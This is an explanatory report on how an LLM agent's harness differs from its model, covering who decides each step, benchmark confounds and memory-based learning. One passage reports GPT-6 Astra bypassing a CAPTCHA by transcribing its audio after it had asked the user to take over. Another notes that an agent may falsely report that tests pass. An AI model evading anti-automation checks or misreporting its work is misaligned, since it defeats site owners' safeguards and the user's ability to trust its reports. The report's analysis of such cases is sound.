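# Telling an LLM agent apart from the model it runs on: what learns, what decides, and who is in control

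## What is an LLM agent made of, and which part of it is the model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text in and puts text out. An LLM agent is a model running inside ordinary software that gives it text, acts on its output and calls it again, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task is done or the run reaches a limit. This software is called the harness, and a common formula is "agent = model + harness". People use agents to repair code, search the web or work through records. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples.

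When people say that "the agent" remembered a preference or decided to run a command, that behaviour may have come from the neural network, a saved file or a line of a programmer's code. Identifying the source requires some knowledge of the agent's parts.

### The model on its own

Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers inside its network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context varies from call to call. It consists of all the text, and sometimes images, that the model receives in that call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes a call as y = LM_m(c), where the model m is a learned function that turns a context c into an output y.

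Within a call, software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The weights turn that sequence of numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler, a small piece of ordinary code, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end. This process repeats with the longer sequence until the output is complete, and software turns the tokens back into text. Because the pick is random, the same weights and context can give different answers. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more or less often without changing the weights.

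The model has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), so anything that carries over to the next call must be kept outside the weights. A chat program appears to remember because it sends the whole conversation again each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account from inside OpenAI, describes Codex doing this, which makes the total data sent grow with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI also offers an option to refer back to an earlier response instead of resending everything, though Codex did not use it at the time. That option stores the history on a server, which is still outside the weights.

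### What the harness adds

Suppose a programmer has the bare model and wants it to repair code. Text alone repairs nothing, so she starts adding software around it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the harness places before the conversation in every request, covering how to use tools, what to avoid and how to format answers. Codex also inserts notes on file permissions, the current folder and the type of command line before the user's first message. The model therefore reads the user's message after text that other people wrote. Claude Code also adds text during a session. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that if the model follows a rule they never wrote, such as crediting a co-author on each saved change to the code, the rule may have come from a reminder that the harness added to the conversation.

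Tool descriptions come next. For each tool, the harness lists a name, a line on what the tool does and the arguments it takes. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. These descriptions are more text in the context, and they don't give the model the ability to run anything.

The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the context to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. Codex ends the turn when the output contains only a message for the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says a run can also end when the user presses Stop, when it reaches a spending cap or a step limit, or when it hits a failure it can't recover from. The step limit in Joshi's own harness is about 100.

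Now she wants tomorrow's session to know what today's session found out. A memory store is a set of files or a database outside the weights, from which the harness puts text back into later contexts. Claude Code keeps notes for each project and, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product, loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of their index at the start of every session. The model's output supplies the wording of the notes, and the harness saves and reloads them. (Whether that counts as learning is a dispute of its own.)

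Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, including the output. A long run can exceed this limit, so compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary to let the run continue. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, the harness sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the new starting context. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. Summaries leave things out, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads separately. If a user said at the start "leave the tests folder alone" and the summary omits it, the model no longer receives that instruction in later calls.

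Finally, she will want some protection against bad commands. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A sandbox sets hard limits on which files and networks a command can reach. Permission rules determine which actions within those limits run immediately, which need a person's approval and which never run. Either can fail while the other works. For example, a program confined to its project folder can still delete everything in that folder.

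In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that the harness leaves all reasoning to the model and "does not second-guess model outputs". A harness can contain a second model, so "everything except the model" has to mean everything except the model whose outputs drive the loop.

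The number of parts is partly a matter of taste. Gertler and colleagues count eight. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and count seven. These harnesses vary far more in size than in their list of parts. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, and the largest have about a million.

### The harness as three procedures

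A parts list does not settle what the harness does at each step. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, needed something tighter, because they wanted to swap harnesses around a fixed model and compare the results on medical tasks. They define a harness as three procedures, h = (C, U, T), and an agent as the pair (m, h). C builds the context, U executes the output and updates the state, and T determines when to stop:

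```
while T(s_t) = 0:
    c_t = C(s_t)
    a_t ~ π_m( · | c_t )
    (o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U( · | s_t, a_t ; x )
```

In words:

- `x` is the task, and `s_t` is the state at step t: the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget.
- `T` checks the state. The loop goes on for as long as T returns 0.
- `C` builds the context `c_t` out of the state, by selecting instructions, tool descriptions and history.
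- `π_m( · | c_t )` stands for the model's probabilities over possible outputs, given that context. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and `a_t` is the output drawn.
- `U` carries out `a_t`, collects the observation `o_t` (a test log, say) and writes the next state, `s_{t+1}`.

The symbol m has no time index because the model stays the same while the state s changes at every step. Anything the agent carries forward is therefore stored in s and can reach the model only through C.

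The harness and the model overlap slightly in two ways. U may call the model, for instance to write the summary during compaction, so some of the harness's work is model output. Wang and colleagues also assign the sampling settings to the harness, along with prompts and stopping rules, so in practice π_m depends partly on settings that the harness sends.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It requires a harness to have, at runtime, a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A plain chat window fails that test, whereas *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) counts a bare prompt-and-response setup as a trivial harness. Mini-SWE-agent never prunes its history, so on a strict reading it fails the context-management requirement, although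 Barbaste and colleagues treat it as a harness. The three-procedure definition includes it, with C simply returning the whole history. This looser definition is better for working out what caused what in a run, because it accounts for every piece of software.

### A failing test, call by call

In a small shop program, the file cart.py adds a discount to the total instead of subtracting it, so a test that expects 90 gets 110. The user types "Fix the failing test." The run below is invented, but it follows the order Anthropic gives for this kind of task: run the tests, look at the error, find and read the source, edit it, and test again. Each call also includes all the text from the rows above it.

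| Call | New text in the context | Text the model returns | What the harness does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt; descriptions of three tools; "Fix the failing test." | `run_command("pytest")` | Finds a rule that allows test runs, and runs the tests | The request and the log: "expected 90, got 110" |
| 2 | The request and the log | `read_file("cart.py")` | Reads the file from disk | The request and the file's text |
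| 3 | The file's text, with the line `return sum(prices) + discount` | `edit_file("cart.py", "+ discount", "- discount")` | Asks the user for approval, gets it, changes the file | The new cart.py on disk; the request and the note "edit applied" |
| 4 | "edit applied" | `run_command("pytest")` | Runs the tests | The request and the log: "1 passed" |
| 5 | "1 passed" | "cart.py added the discount instead of subtracting it. I corrected the sign, and the test passes." | Finds no tool call, shows the message, ends the turn | The final message |

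C assembled the second column, U did the work shown in the last two, and T ended the run after call 5. The model supplied only the middle column. A sampler picked each output in that column, so another run might have gone differently. For instance, the agent might have read cart.py before running any test.

After the session, the disk holds a corrected cart.py and a transcript, but the model's weights are unchanged. A new session starts with a fresh context, and nothing about cart.py or its discount reaches the model unless the harness loads the transcript, a saved note or the file itself.

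Each entry in the middle column is a string of characters, not an action. In call 1, the harness receives something like `{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`. It has to parse that string, match the name to a program and start the program. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* places the border between model and harness where model output enters ordinary code. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". If the user had declined the edit in call 3, the plus sign would have stayed in place, however well-formed the request, and the harness would have reported the refusal in the next context. Programmers can also write rules that block requests automatically.

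The closing message is also only text. A model can return "the test passes" when no test has run. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Harness, scaffold, wrapper

The word "harness" is much older than computing. De Macedo traces it to the Old French *harneis*, meaning equipment or armour. In English it meant fighting gear around 1300 and, soon after, the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart. Software testers later used it in "test harness", for software that runs code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers in "evaluation harness", for software that puts a system through standard tasks and scores it. "Agent harness" is the most recent use. According to Barbaste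 and colleagues, the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" spread in early 2026 through a series of articles that a writer named Trivedy published with the software company LangChain. It has since appeared in a university textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the image of a horse.

The older sense of "harness" is still in use, which causes confusion between an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, and an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. The test-running software for SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repair tasks, is called a harness in the older sense, so a remark about "the SWE-bench harness" may not be about how any agent works.

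"Scaffold" originally meant what software assembles before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) separates the scaffolding from the harness by when each one operates. In OpenDev, the coding agent the paper describes, scaffolding builds the agent before the first prompt, and the harness handles everything afterwards. This split is reasonable, but OpenDev's own code does not quite follow it, since one function rebuilds the prompt and the tool descriptions whenever the set of tools changes. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction for a similar reason, because the harness keeps recomputing the scaffold during the run.

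Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, instead distinguishes "scaffolding" from "harness" by function. It puts context management under scaffolding, while Bui puts it under harness. It wrote its glossary after a colleague asked around at a research conference and got conflicting explanations. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, writing "agent harness (or scaffold)". "Wrapper" is used even more loosely. This report uses "harness" for all three.

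### Why "Claude Code did it" is ambiguous

A product's name may refer to the harness, the model, or both. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." But Claude is a family of models, and a user can switch between them during a session, so the model can change while the product's name stays the same.

The name "Codex" is even more ambiguous. Bolin explains that it covers a suite of products, including a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, which all share one harness. OpenAI also has a model called gpt-5.2-codex, so "Codex fixed the bug" could refer to the harness, one of the products or the model. A harness also doesn't always run the model its name suggests. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models, including Gemma and Qwen, under both Codex and Claude Code, so they used Claude Code without a Claude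 model.

Even Anthropic's own guide to Claude Code uses "Claude" for both the model and the harness. It states that "Claude decides" refers to the model, but it also describes Claude as compacting the conversation and asking before file edits, which are jobs of the harness. Identifying the agent in a given run requires at least the model's version, the harness and its version, and the settings in force. Gertler and colleagues want developers to keep a standard record of these, because a harness can change between releases and, where an agent edits its own tools or configuration, during a run.

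## Who makes each decision during an agent's run?

In the cart.py run, the model returned the text of an edit, a permission rule sent that text to the user, and the user approved it. The sentence "the agent decided to edit the file" describes these three steps as one. To separate such steps, we can go through a run one decision at a time and identify what determined each.

The model, the controller logic, the operator and the user each settle some of the decisions during an agent's run. Controller logic is the set of rules in the harness, mostly written by programmers, that fix what happens next whatever output the model favours. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it instructions, tools and permissions. The user types the request, and on a programmer's own laptop the operator and the user are often the same person. Below, a model or a rule "decides"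 something only in the sense that the outcome depended on it.

### The decision points

| Decision | What usually settles it in a coding agent | What else can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the context | Controller logic, which selects and orders the text | The user's request, the operator's instructions, files that earlier tool calls fetched |
| Which options the model has | The operator, by choosing the tools | A second model that shortlists tools |
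| Which option becomes a proposal | The model, with a random draw by the sampler | Controller logic, where code fixes the next step |
| Whether the proposal runs | Permission rules | The user, or a classifier model |
| Whether to try again after a failure | The model for a failed command, controller logic for a dropped connection | The user |
| When to stop | The model, by returning a message without a tool call | A step limit, a spending cap, the Stop button |

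*From Prompt to Harness* (2026), which builds a small Codex-like agent from scratch, points out that the harness also selects what goes into the record after a tool has run. A model may request a 10,000-line test log and get only the last 200 lines in its next context. If its next edit is a bad guess, the missing lines may explain the mistake better than anything about the model.

When a model makes a decision during a run, it may not be the agent's main model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends putting small, fast models inside the harness to select tools, screen for safety and check results. It estimates that a 20-step loop would contain about 60 of these quick decisions, in addition to the main model's 20 outputs.

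Whether a proposal runs can depend on a permission that someone granted days earlier. According to Joshi, some harnesses start harmless calls, such as reading a file, before the model finishes its output. If the connection then drops and the harness discards the partial output, the read has still happened, even though the final record of the conversation may not include the request.

The model and the code share the decision about when to stop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why programmers rarely leave that decision to the model alone: a loop without outside limits can run forever, or keep starting more agents until the money runs out.

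A run can also stop without anyone accepting its result. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) added a final check to agents that handle returns and orders for a simulated shop. The check rejected 83 of 137 runs that had gone wrong (61%) and 16 of 92 that had gone right (17%). It was a second call to the same model, which received at most the last eight messages and had no access to the shop's database. Because the check came after the run, it decided only whether the job counted as done, and rejecting the result did not reverse a wrong refund.

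### From fixed workflows to agents

Systems vary a great deal in how many of the table's decisions they leave to the model, and for years people called nearly all of them agents. In his blog note *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume that everyone else shares their definition. The note recommended an Anthropic engineering post of the same title, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024. Anthropic's customers used "agent" both for systems that worked alone for long periods and for systems that followed a script. Schluntz and Zhang called all of these "agentic systems" and divided them into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

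The post describes five kinds of workflow, and the model decides more in some than in others. It decides least in prompt chaining, where code calls the model for an outline, checks the outline against set criteria, then calls the model again for the document. In parallelization, code runs several calls at once and combines the answers, perhaps by a vote. An evaluator-optimizer workflow alternates between one call that drafts and another that criticises, so a model's evaluation can affect how long the loop runs. In routing, a model (or an older kind of classifier) labels a customer's message as a refund request or a technical problem, and code sends it down the matching branch, so the model can choose only among branches a programmer built.

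In the fifth, orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a job into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and hands them to other model calls. The post calls this a workflow, although the model chooses much of the path. Agents also usually keep some fixed code, such as a maximum number of steps. It seems better to treat the distinction between workflows and agents as a range, and to apply it to each decision separately. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, still uses the two categories.

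*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) sorts 13 coding agents along this range by reading their source code. In nine of them, including Codex's command-line program and mini-SWE-agent, the model selects the tools and controls the exploration. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, code fixes the sequence of steps and calls the model at set points. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within each stage, while code controls the moves between stages. Aider leaves the outer loop to the user and gives the model no tools to call. If Aider edits the wrong file because the user selected it, the mistake is the user's, whereas in the nine model-driven agents the model is responsible for finding the right file.

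Besides the path, systems differ in what checks the model's output before it takes effect. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines this in public templates for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In some templates the output triggers an action directly, while in others it first passes a coded check or a human reviewer. A workflow with a fixed path can therefore send an email that nobody has read, and an agent that chooses its own steps may need a person's approval for every command. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the amount of human involvement as a separate dimension from the system's reach.

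### A formula for the action

One line of probability covers every system on this range. For a single step:

```
P(action | state) = Σ_y  P(y | context, model) × P(action | y, harness)
```

The sum is over every possible model output y. The first factor is the probability that the model returns y, given the context. The second is the probability that y leads to this action once the harness has parsed it and applied its rules. The second factor is often 1 or 0, because a rule either lets a call through or blocks it. It can also be in between, for example when the harness passes the proposal to a user who approves about half of such requests. The rules may depend on stored state, such as the size of a claim, so "harness" in the formula includes any data its rules use.

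The sum is there because different outputs can produce the same action. For example, a model might write a database query in either of two formats, and the harness would run the same query.

The harness enters the formula twice, since it also builds the context in the first factor. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give a version in which the second factor is always 1 or 0, and conclude that the weights alone do not determine the agent's behaviour. To measure this, they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in the page description without changing the contents, the available actions or the rewards. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. When they instead presented the menu of actions as a list, the success rate barely changed (86.0%).

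The model produced the wrong clicks, but a change in the harness caused them. A larger model trained on many page layouts might well perform better, so the size of the drop is specific to this case.

### A refund, worked through

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund claims and is choosing between two models. Given the same claims, model A proposes a refund in 90% of cases and model B in 30%. The shop's harness contains a coded rule that always pays claims under $50, whatever the model returns. For larger claims it pays if the model proposes a refund and refuses if not. The formula gives:

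```
$20 claim, model A:   0.9 × 1  +  0.1 × 1  =  1.0
$20 claim, model B:   0.3 × 1  +  0.7 × 1  =  1.0
$80 claim, model A:   0.9 × 1  +  0.1 × 0  =  0.9
$80 claim, model B:   0.3 × 1  +  0.7 × 0  =  0.3
```

In each line, the first product covers outputs that propose a refund and the second covers outputs that don't. On the $20 claim, both agents pay every time, so the model's output doesn't affect the result, even though the log contains one that reads like a careful judgement. On the $80 claim, the model's output determines whether each agent pays.

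Overall payment rates make this difference look smaller. If 80% of the shop's claims are under $50, the agent with model A pays 98% of all claims and the agent with model B pays 86%. A manager comparing those two figures would think the models fairly similar, but their payment rates differ by 60 percentage points on the claims they decide.

The shop could instead have written "always pay claims under $50" in the system prompt, which would act through the first factor by changing the context. Model A might then propose a refund on 99% of small claims and model B on 95%, so one small claim in twenty would still fail under B. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for the coded version because "compliance is no longer sampled" when the program enforces a rule. But the coded rule is less flexible, and the shop will also pay a $20 claim that is obviously fraudulent. Anthropic mentions refunds as an action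 that customer-support systems can leave to ordinary code.

### Changing one part at a time

We can test whether one part of the system decided something by changing that part, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. In the refund example, swapping model A for model B doesn't change the decision on the $20 claim, but it shifts the refund rate on the $80 claim by 60 percentage points.

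Removing the rule lowers the share of small claims refunded from 100% to 90% with model A and to 30% with model B. The rule therefore determines the outcome of one small claim in ten with model A and seven in ten with model B, so its effect depends on the model.

The test can also miss a cause. Suppose the rule pays a $20 claim that model A would have paid anyway. Removing the rule doesn't change the outcome, because model A proposes the refund. Swapping in a model that would refuse doesn't change it either, because the rule still pays. Either part is enough to produce the refund, so the test detects their effect only when both are changed together.

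A single rerun proves little when a sampler picks each output at random, so the test has to compare rates over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lists five interventions on a recorded run for this test: draw the model's output again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or swap the model from some step onward. Drawing again changes only the random sample, so it is the natural baseline. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar baseline as a placebo. It restores the situation before a step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then subtracts the success rate of runs that continued from the original action, because some runs would have turned out differently even without the substitution.

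A narrower test is enough for studying one decision rather than the final outcome. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps every earlier step fixed, edits only the context at that decision, and compares repeated outputs from the model. This keeps later steps, which can diverge for unrelated reasons, from affecting the comparison.

Holding the rest fixed is the hard part in practice, because a replay may restore the files but not the clock or a website's contents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) asks researchers to measure how often a restored run behaves like the original before they draw conclusions from it, and reports that the earlier methods it reviews don't include this measurement.

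### How much one planning agent left to its model

In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (April 2026), Jung and Son built a harness in four layers and tested a version with each layer added. Their agent plays a noisy version of Battleship on an 8 × 8 board with 14 ship cells, 40 shots and up to 15 questions about where the ships are. The first layer tracks the probability of a ship in each cell and fires at the most likely one. The second adds planning, which scores possible shots and questions by how much each should narrow down the ships' locations. The third adds coded rules for changing strategy when predictions keep failing, and the fourth lets a model write that change of strategy. Each version played 54 games. Jung and Son also had models play without any of these layers.

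| Version | Turns that call a model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0% | 50.0% |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With coded changes of strategy | 0% | 55.6% |
| With changes of strategy from a model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, no support | 100% | 0.0% |
| gpt-5-nano, no support | 100% | 29.6% |
| gpt-5-mini, no support | 100% | 77.8% |

Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 points without any model calls. The 95% intervals that Jung and Son report for the first two results (37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9) overlap slightly, although the paper describes them as separate. The gain is still large for 54 games. The drop after the second row is harder to interpret because, as Jung and Son acknowledge, the third layer also changed how the harness rationed its questions.

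In the fourth version, the model could only propose new settings for the planner, not choose shots. It could do so only when four conditions held: the harness's confidence was below a threshold, it had stayed low for at least two turns, no change had happened in the last three turns, and a preview predicted a gain. The harness never called the model when the threshold was 0, and called it on 4.3% of turns when the threshold was 1, the highest setting.

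Jung and Son say, correctly, that they measured that figure and did not set it as a quota. But they did set the conditions that produced it, so 4.3% describes their gate and not how much Battleship needs a model. The last row of the table supports this reading, because gpt-5-mini made every choice itself and won about as often as the planning harness, which means either the code or the model can supply the skill. Battleship also suits coded planning unusually well, and the model behind the gate was small, so the split between code and model could be quite different on other tasks.

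### Scores that do not depend on the model

If code makes the decisions, a test of the agent can't rank the models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from a mock data service that adds errors and duplicates, then clean the records and submit them. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no model scored 96.8.

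The harness was retrying failed requests, going through the pages, removing duplicates and submitting the result, and these were the skills the benchmark was meant to test. Separately, the scoring program graded only the form of the submission and never compared the records with the true ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

The September paper changes each part alone and then both together, with seven models on a task full of duplicates. The table gives the gap between the best and worst model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

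| | Original scoring | Scoring against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness makes the decisions | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Model makes the decisions | 0.948 | 1.000 |

In the top row, all seven models submitted byte-identical files, so better scoring could not reveal any differences among them. In the bottom row, four models scored 1.000 against the true records, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. The original scoring gave Llama 0.523 even though its submissions were entirely wrong.

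Zhang and colleagues require that every decision a benchmark claims to measure be one that the harness leaves to the model (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). If a benchmark fails this requirement, the testers can either hand the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as a result for the whole system. A shop that tested its two models only on $20 claims would have the same problem.

Letting models make a decision does not guarantee that the decision will reveal differences between them. In an intermediate version, the model could only choose whether to retry or skip after an error, and no model skipped in 120 runs. Leaving everything to the model tests clerical work as well as judgement. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in the intermediate version, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the whole set itself. Its score of zero is therefore poor evidence of how it handles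 errors. These results all come from one artificial data-cleaning job. The harness also affected scores on another benchmark, and a later section covers how much it matters in general.

### Who starts a repair

In *Finding the Right Fit* (October 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues studied current models in full-size harnesses. They labeled each important step in a run by what set it off. A step is model-initiated if the model took it unprompted, prompted if it followed a message from the harness, and system-performed if the harness did it alone. They compared ten pairs of runs on hard command-line tasks, using the same model and task within each pair but running one in OpenHands and the other in PI. The runs contained 192 signs that something had gone wrong, such as an error message, and the model began the response to 180 of them without prompting.

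That count leaves out failures that never reached the model, so it is weaker evidence that models control recovery than it appears. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs on two benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands has a "stuck detector", a rule that ends a run after repeated identical failures. It ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them a single model, Kimi K3, kept sending the same incomplete edit request. Both the model and the rule contributed to those 48 failures, because the model produced the malformed request and the rule removed any chance to correct it.

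A harness's time limit on a call can determine whether a task succeeds. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program. Under PI, the call hung until the 40-minute deadline and the task failed. Under a third harness, openJiuwen, the same mistake made the call hang for 300 seconds before the harness cut it off and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the missing command, found that the picture had already been saved, checked it and passed. The comparison comes close to isolating the time limit, but the openJiuwen run had already been through two crashes that the PI run never had, and the early save was luck.

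Steps that a model takes after an automatic prompt are the hardest to assign. GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, while running under three harnesses. Each time, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the runs ended there and scored zero. The third ran under openJiuwen, which sends a standard message to continue with the original task whenever a round ends without a completion marker. After receiving this message twice, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and earned full marks. The model came up with the method, but it had already asked the user to take over, and it continued only after an automatic message that had nothing to do with CAPTCHAs.

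However, a prompt that comes before a step does not always cause it. The continuation message appeared in 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks in that collection, but it changed the result relative to both other harnesses only in the CAPTCHA case. Another openJiuwen message, an instruction for the model to recheck every requirement before finishing, appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 command-line tasks but did not determine the result in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. They counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary by chance, so the cases show what can happen more than how often it happens.

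### "But people wrote the code"

Someone could object that none of this code decides anything. A stuck detector is a few lines a programmer wrote, and the $50 rule is the shop's policy written as code. On this view, people make the decisions, and crediting the harness is as confused as crediting "the agent".

People do set the rules, as the objection says, but a person trying to fix an agent needs to know both what carries out a decision and who set the rule behind it. On the $20 claim, the coded rule carries out the decision, and the shop's manager set that rule. If she attributes generous payouts on small claims to the model, she will buy a different model and see no change. If she knows about the rule but thinks it is a fixed part of the software, she may not realise that she can have it rewritten by the afternoon.

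The objection would also apply to the model, because the organisation that trained it chose the data and methods that produced its weights. If the harness decides nothing because people made it, then the model decides nothing either, and we have no way to explain why A and B treat an $80 claim differently.

Whoever wrote the $50 rule still had closer control over the result than the model's developer did, because they could say in advance which claims would be paid. Nobody at the developer chose this shop's 90% refund rate or could have worked it out by inspecting the model's weights.

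Programmers don't foresee everything either. It's unlikely that anyone working on PI wanted a forgotten GIMP command to use up 40 minutes, and the missing time limit had that effect all the same. According to Joshi, builders settle most such matters in code and rarely write them down, so the honest answer to "who set this rule?" is sometimes that nobody considered the case. (Who is legally responsible for the outcome is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

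Often, though, a particular person makes the decision. Suppose the user in the cart.py example clicked "always allow" for test runs on Monday. On Thursday the model returns a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them without asking her. She made that decision on Monday, and the harness applied it through a stored rule that she can withdraw.

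## Can an agent learn if its model's weights stay the same?

The user's "always allow" click changed what the agent did on Thursday, although the model's weights were the same as on Monday. A harness can store more than permissions, such as notes on what went wrong in past jobs. If it loads those notes into later contexts, the agent may succeed more often next month with the same model. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined, but where the improvement is stored is a matter of fact that determines how long it lasts, who else gets it and how someone could remove it.

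### Four things people call learning

Suppose the tests for a shop's website run only with the option `--db=local`. An agent gets two errors before the model returns the right command.

For the rest of that session, the errors and the working command stay in the context, so the model will probably return the right command again. This is called in-context learning, and it became well known in 2020, when researchers showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, with no training. The effect ends with the session, or sooner if compaction drops the command.

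The harness could also save the line "run tests with --db=local" in a memory store and load it next week. Or it could save a skill, which is a reusable procedure that often includes working code. In this case, the skill might be a script that starts the local database, runs the tests and collects the log. Finally, the developer could train the model on records of sessions like this one. The model might then return the right command even if the context doesn't mention it.

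| | What changes | How long it lasts | Who else gets it | How to inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation in one context | The text of the current context | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | Nobody | Read the transcript; start a new session |
| Note in a memory store | A file or database entry | Until someone edits or deletes it | Any agent that loads the same store | Read the entry; delete it and its copies |
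| Skill | Saved instructions and code | Until someone edits or deletes it | Anyone who copies the files and has the tools they need | Read and run the code; delete the files |
| Weight update | Numbers inside the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses that version | Test the model's outputs; there is no single entry to delete |

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off among the methods in this table. Changing weights takes the most resources but gives the most stable recall. Stored text takes few resources to write and is easy to read, but it helps only when the harness retrieves it at the right moment.

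In 2023, two systems popularized the idea of keeping lessons outside the model's weights. Reflexion saved a model's written reflections on its failed attempts, and Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working code in a growing library of skills.

### Which term changes

One line of notation covers all four. It comes from Zhao, Tu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*:

```
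(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)
```

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state that the harness stores outside the weights, and e for an experience, such as a record of a failed test run. U is whatever procedure turns the old θ and s into the new ones.

```
Adaptation in one context:    (θ, s)  →  (θ,  s)
Note saved to a store:        (θ, s)  →  (θ,  s′)
Skill added or rewritten:     (θ, s)  →  (θ,  s′)
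Training on the experience:   (θ, s)  →  (θ′, s)
```

The first line shows no change because s here means only what remains after the session ends. Zhao and colleagues also use s for the harness's running state, which includes the current context, so in that sense s does change temporarily. A system can change both terms at once. An agent that rewrites its own harness also changes s, and the next section covers this case.

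Zhao and colleagues exclude the environment the agent works in from both terms. After the cart.py run, the shop's tests pass because the file on disk is correct. The agent is no better at repairing code than before, and if someone restored the old file, it would have to find the bug again.

### The read, act, write loop of Memento-Skills

In *Memento-Skills* (March 2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues built an agent that changes its skills after it fails, while the weights of its main model stay the same. It starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and works through training questions in a loop.

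1. **Read.** A router, which is a small separate network, matches the question to a skill in the library. If nothing fits, the harness can have the model write a new skill.
2. **Act.** The harness puts the question, the skill and a list of general tips into the context, and the model works through the steps to an answer.
3. **Judge.** A judge compares the answer with the correct one, and the harness updates the skill's success rate, which is its successes divided by its uses.
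4. **Write.** After a wrong answer, the harness adds a tip to the list. A model then reads the record of the attempt, picks out the skill most responsible for the error and rewrites its files. If that skill's success rate has fallen below a threshold over enough uses, the model writes a replacement instead. The harness runs the changed skill on a made-up test case and restores the old version if it fails.
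5. **Retry.** The agent attempts the same question again with the changed skill, up to a set number of times.

In the style of the earlier formula for an agent's actions, the behaviour of this agent is:

```
P(action | task, store) = Σ_skill  P(skill | task, store) × P(action | task, skill, model)
```

The last factor stays the same for any given skill and task because the model does not change. The agent's behaviour changes because the router selects new or rewritten skills from the library.

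Zhou and colleagues tested this with Gemini-3.1-Flash on two sets of questions. GAIA's questions require finding facts with web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard academic questions written by experts. For comparison, they also tested a version of the agent that kept the retrieval and feedback but never rewrote or added a skill after a failure.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
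|---|---|---|
| Training questions / test questions | 100 / 65 | 788 / 342 |
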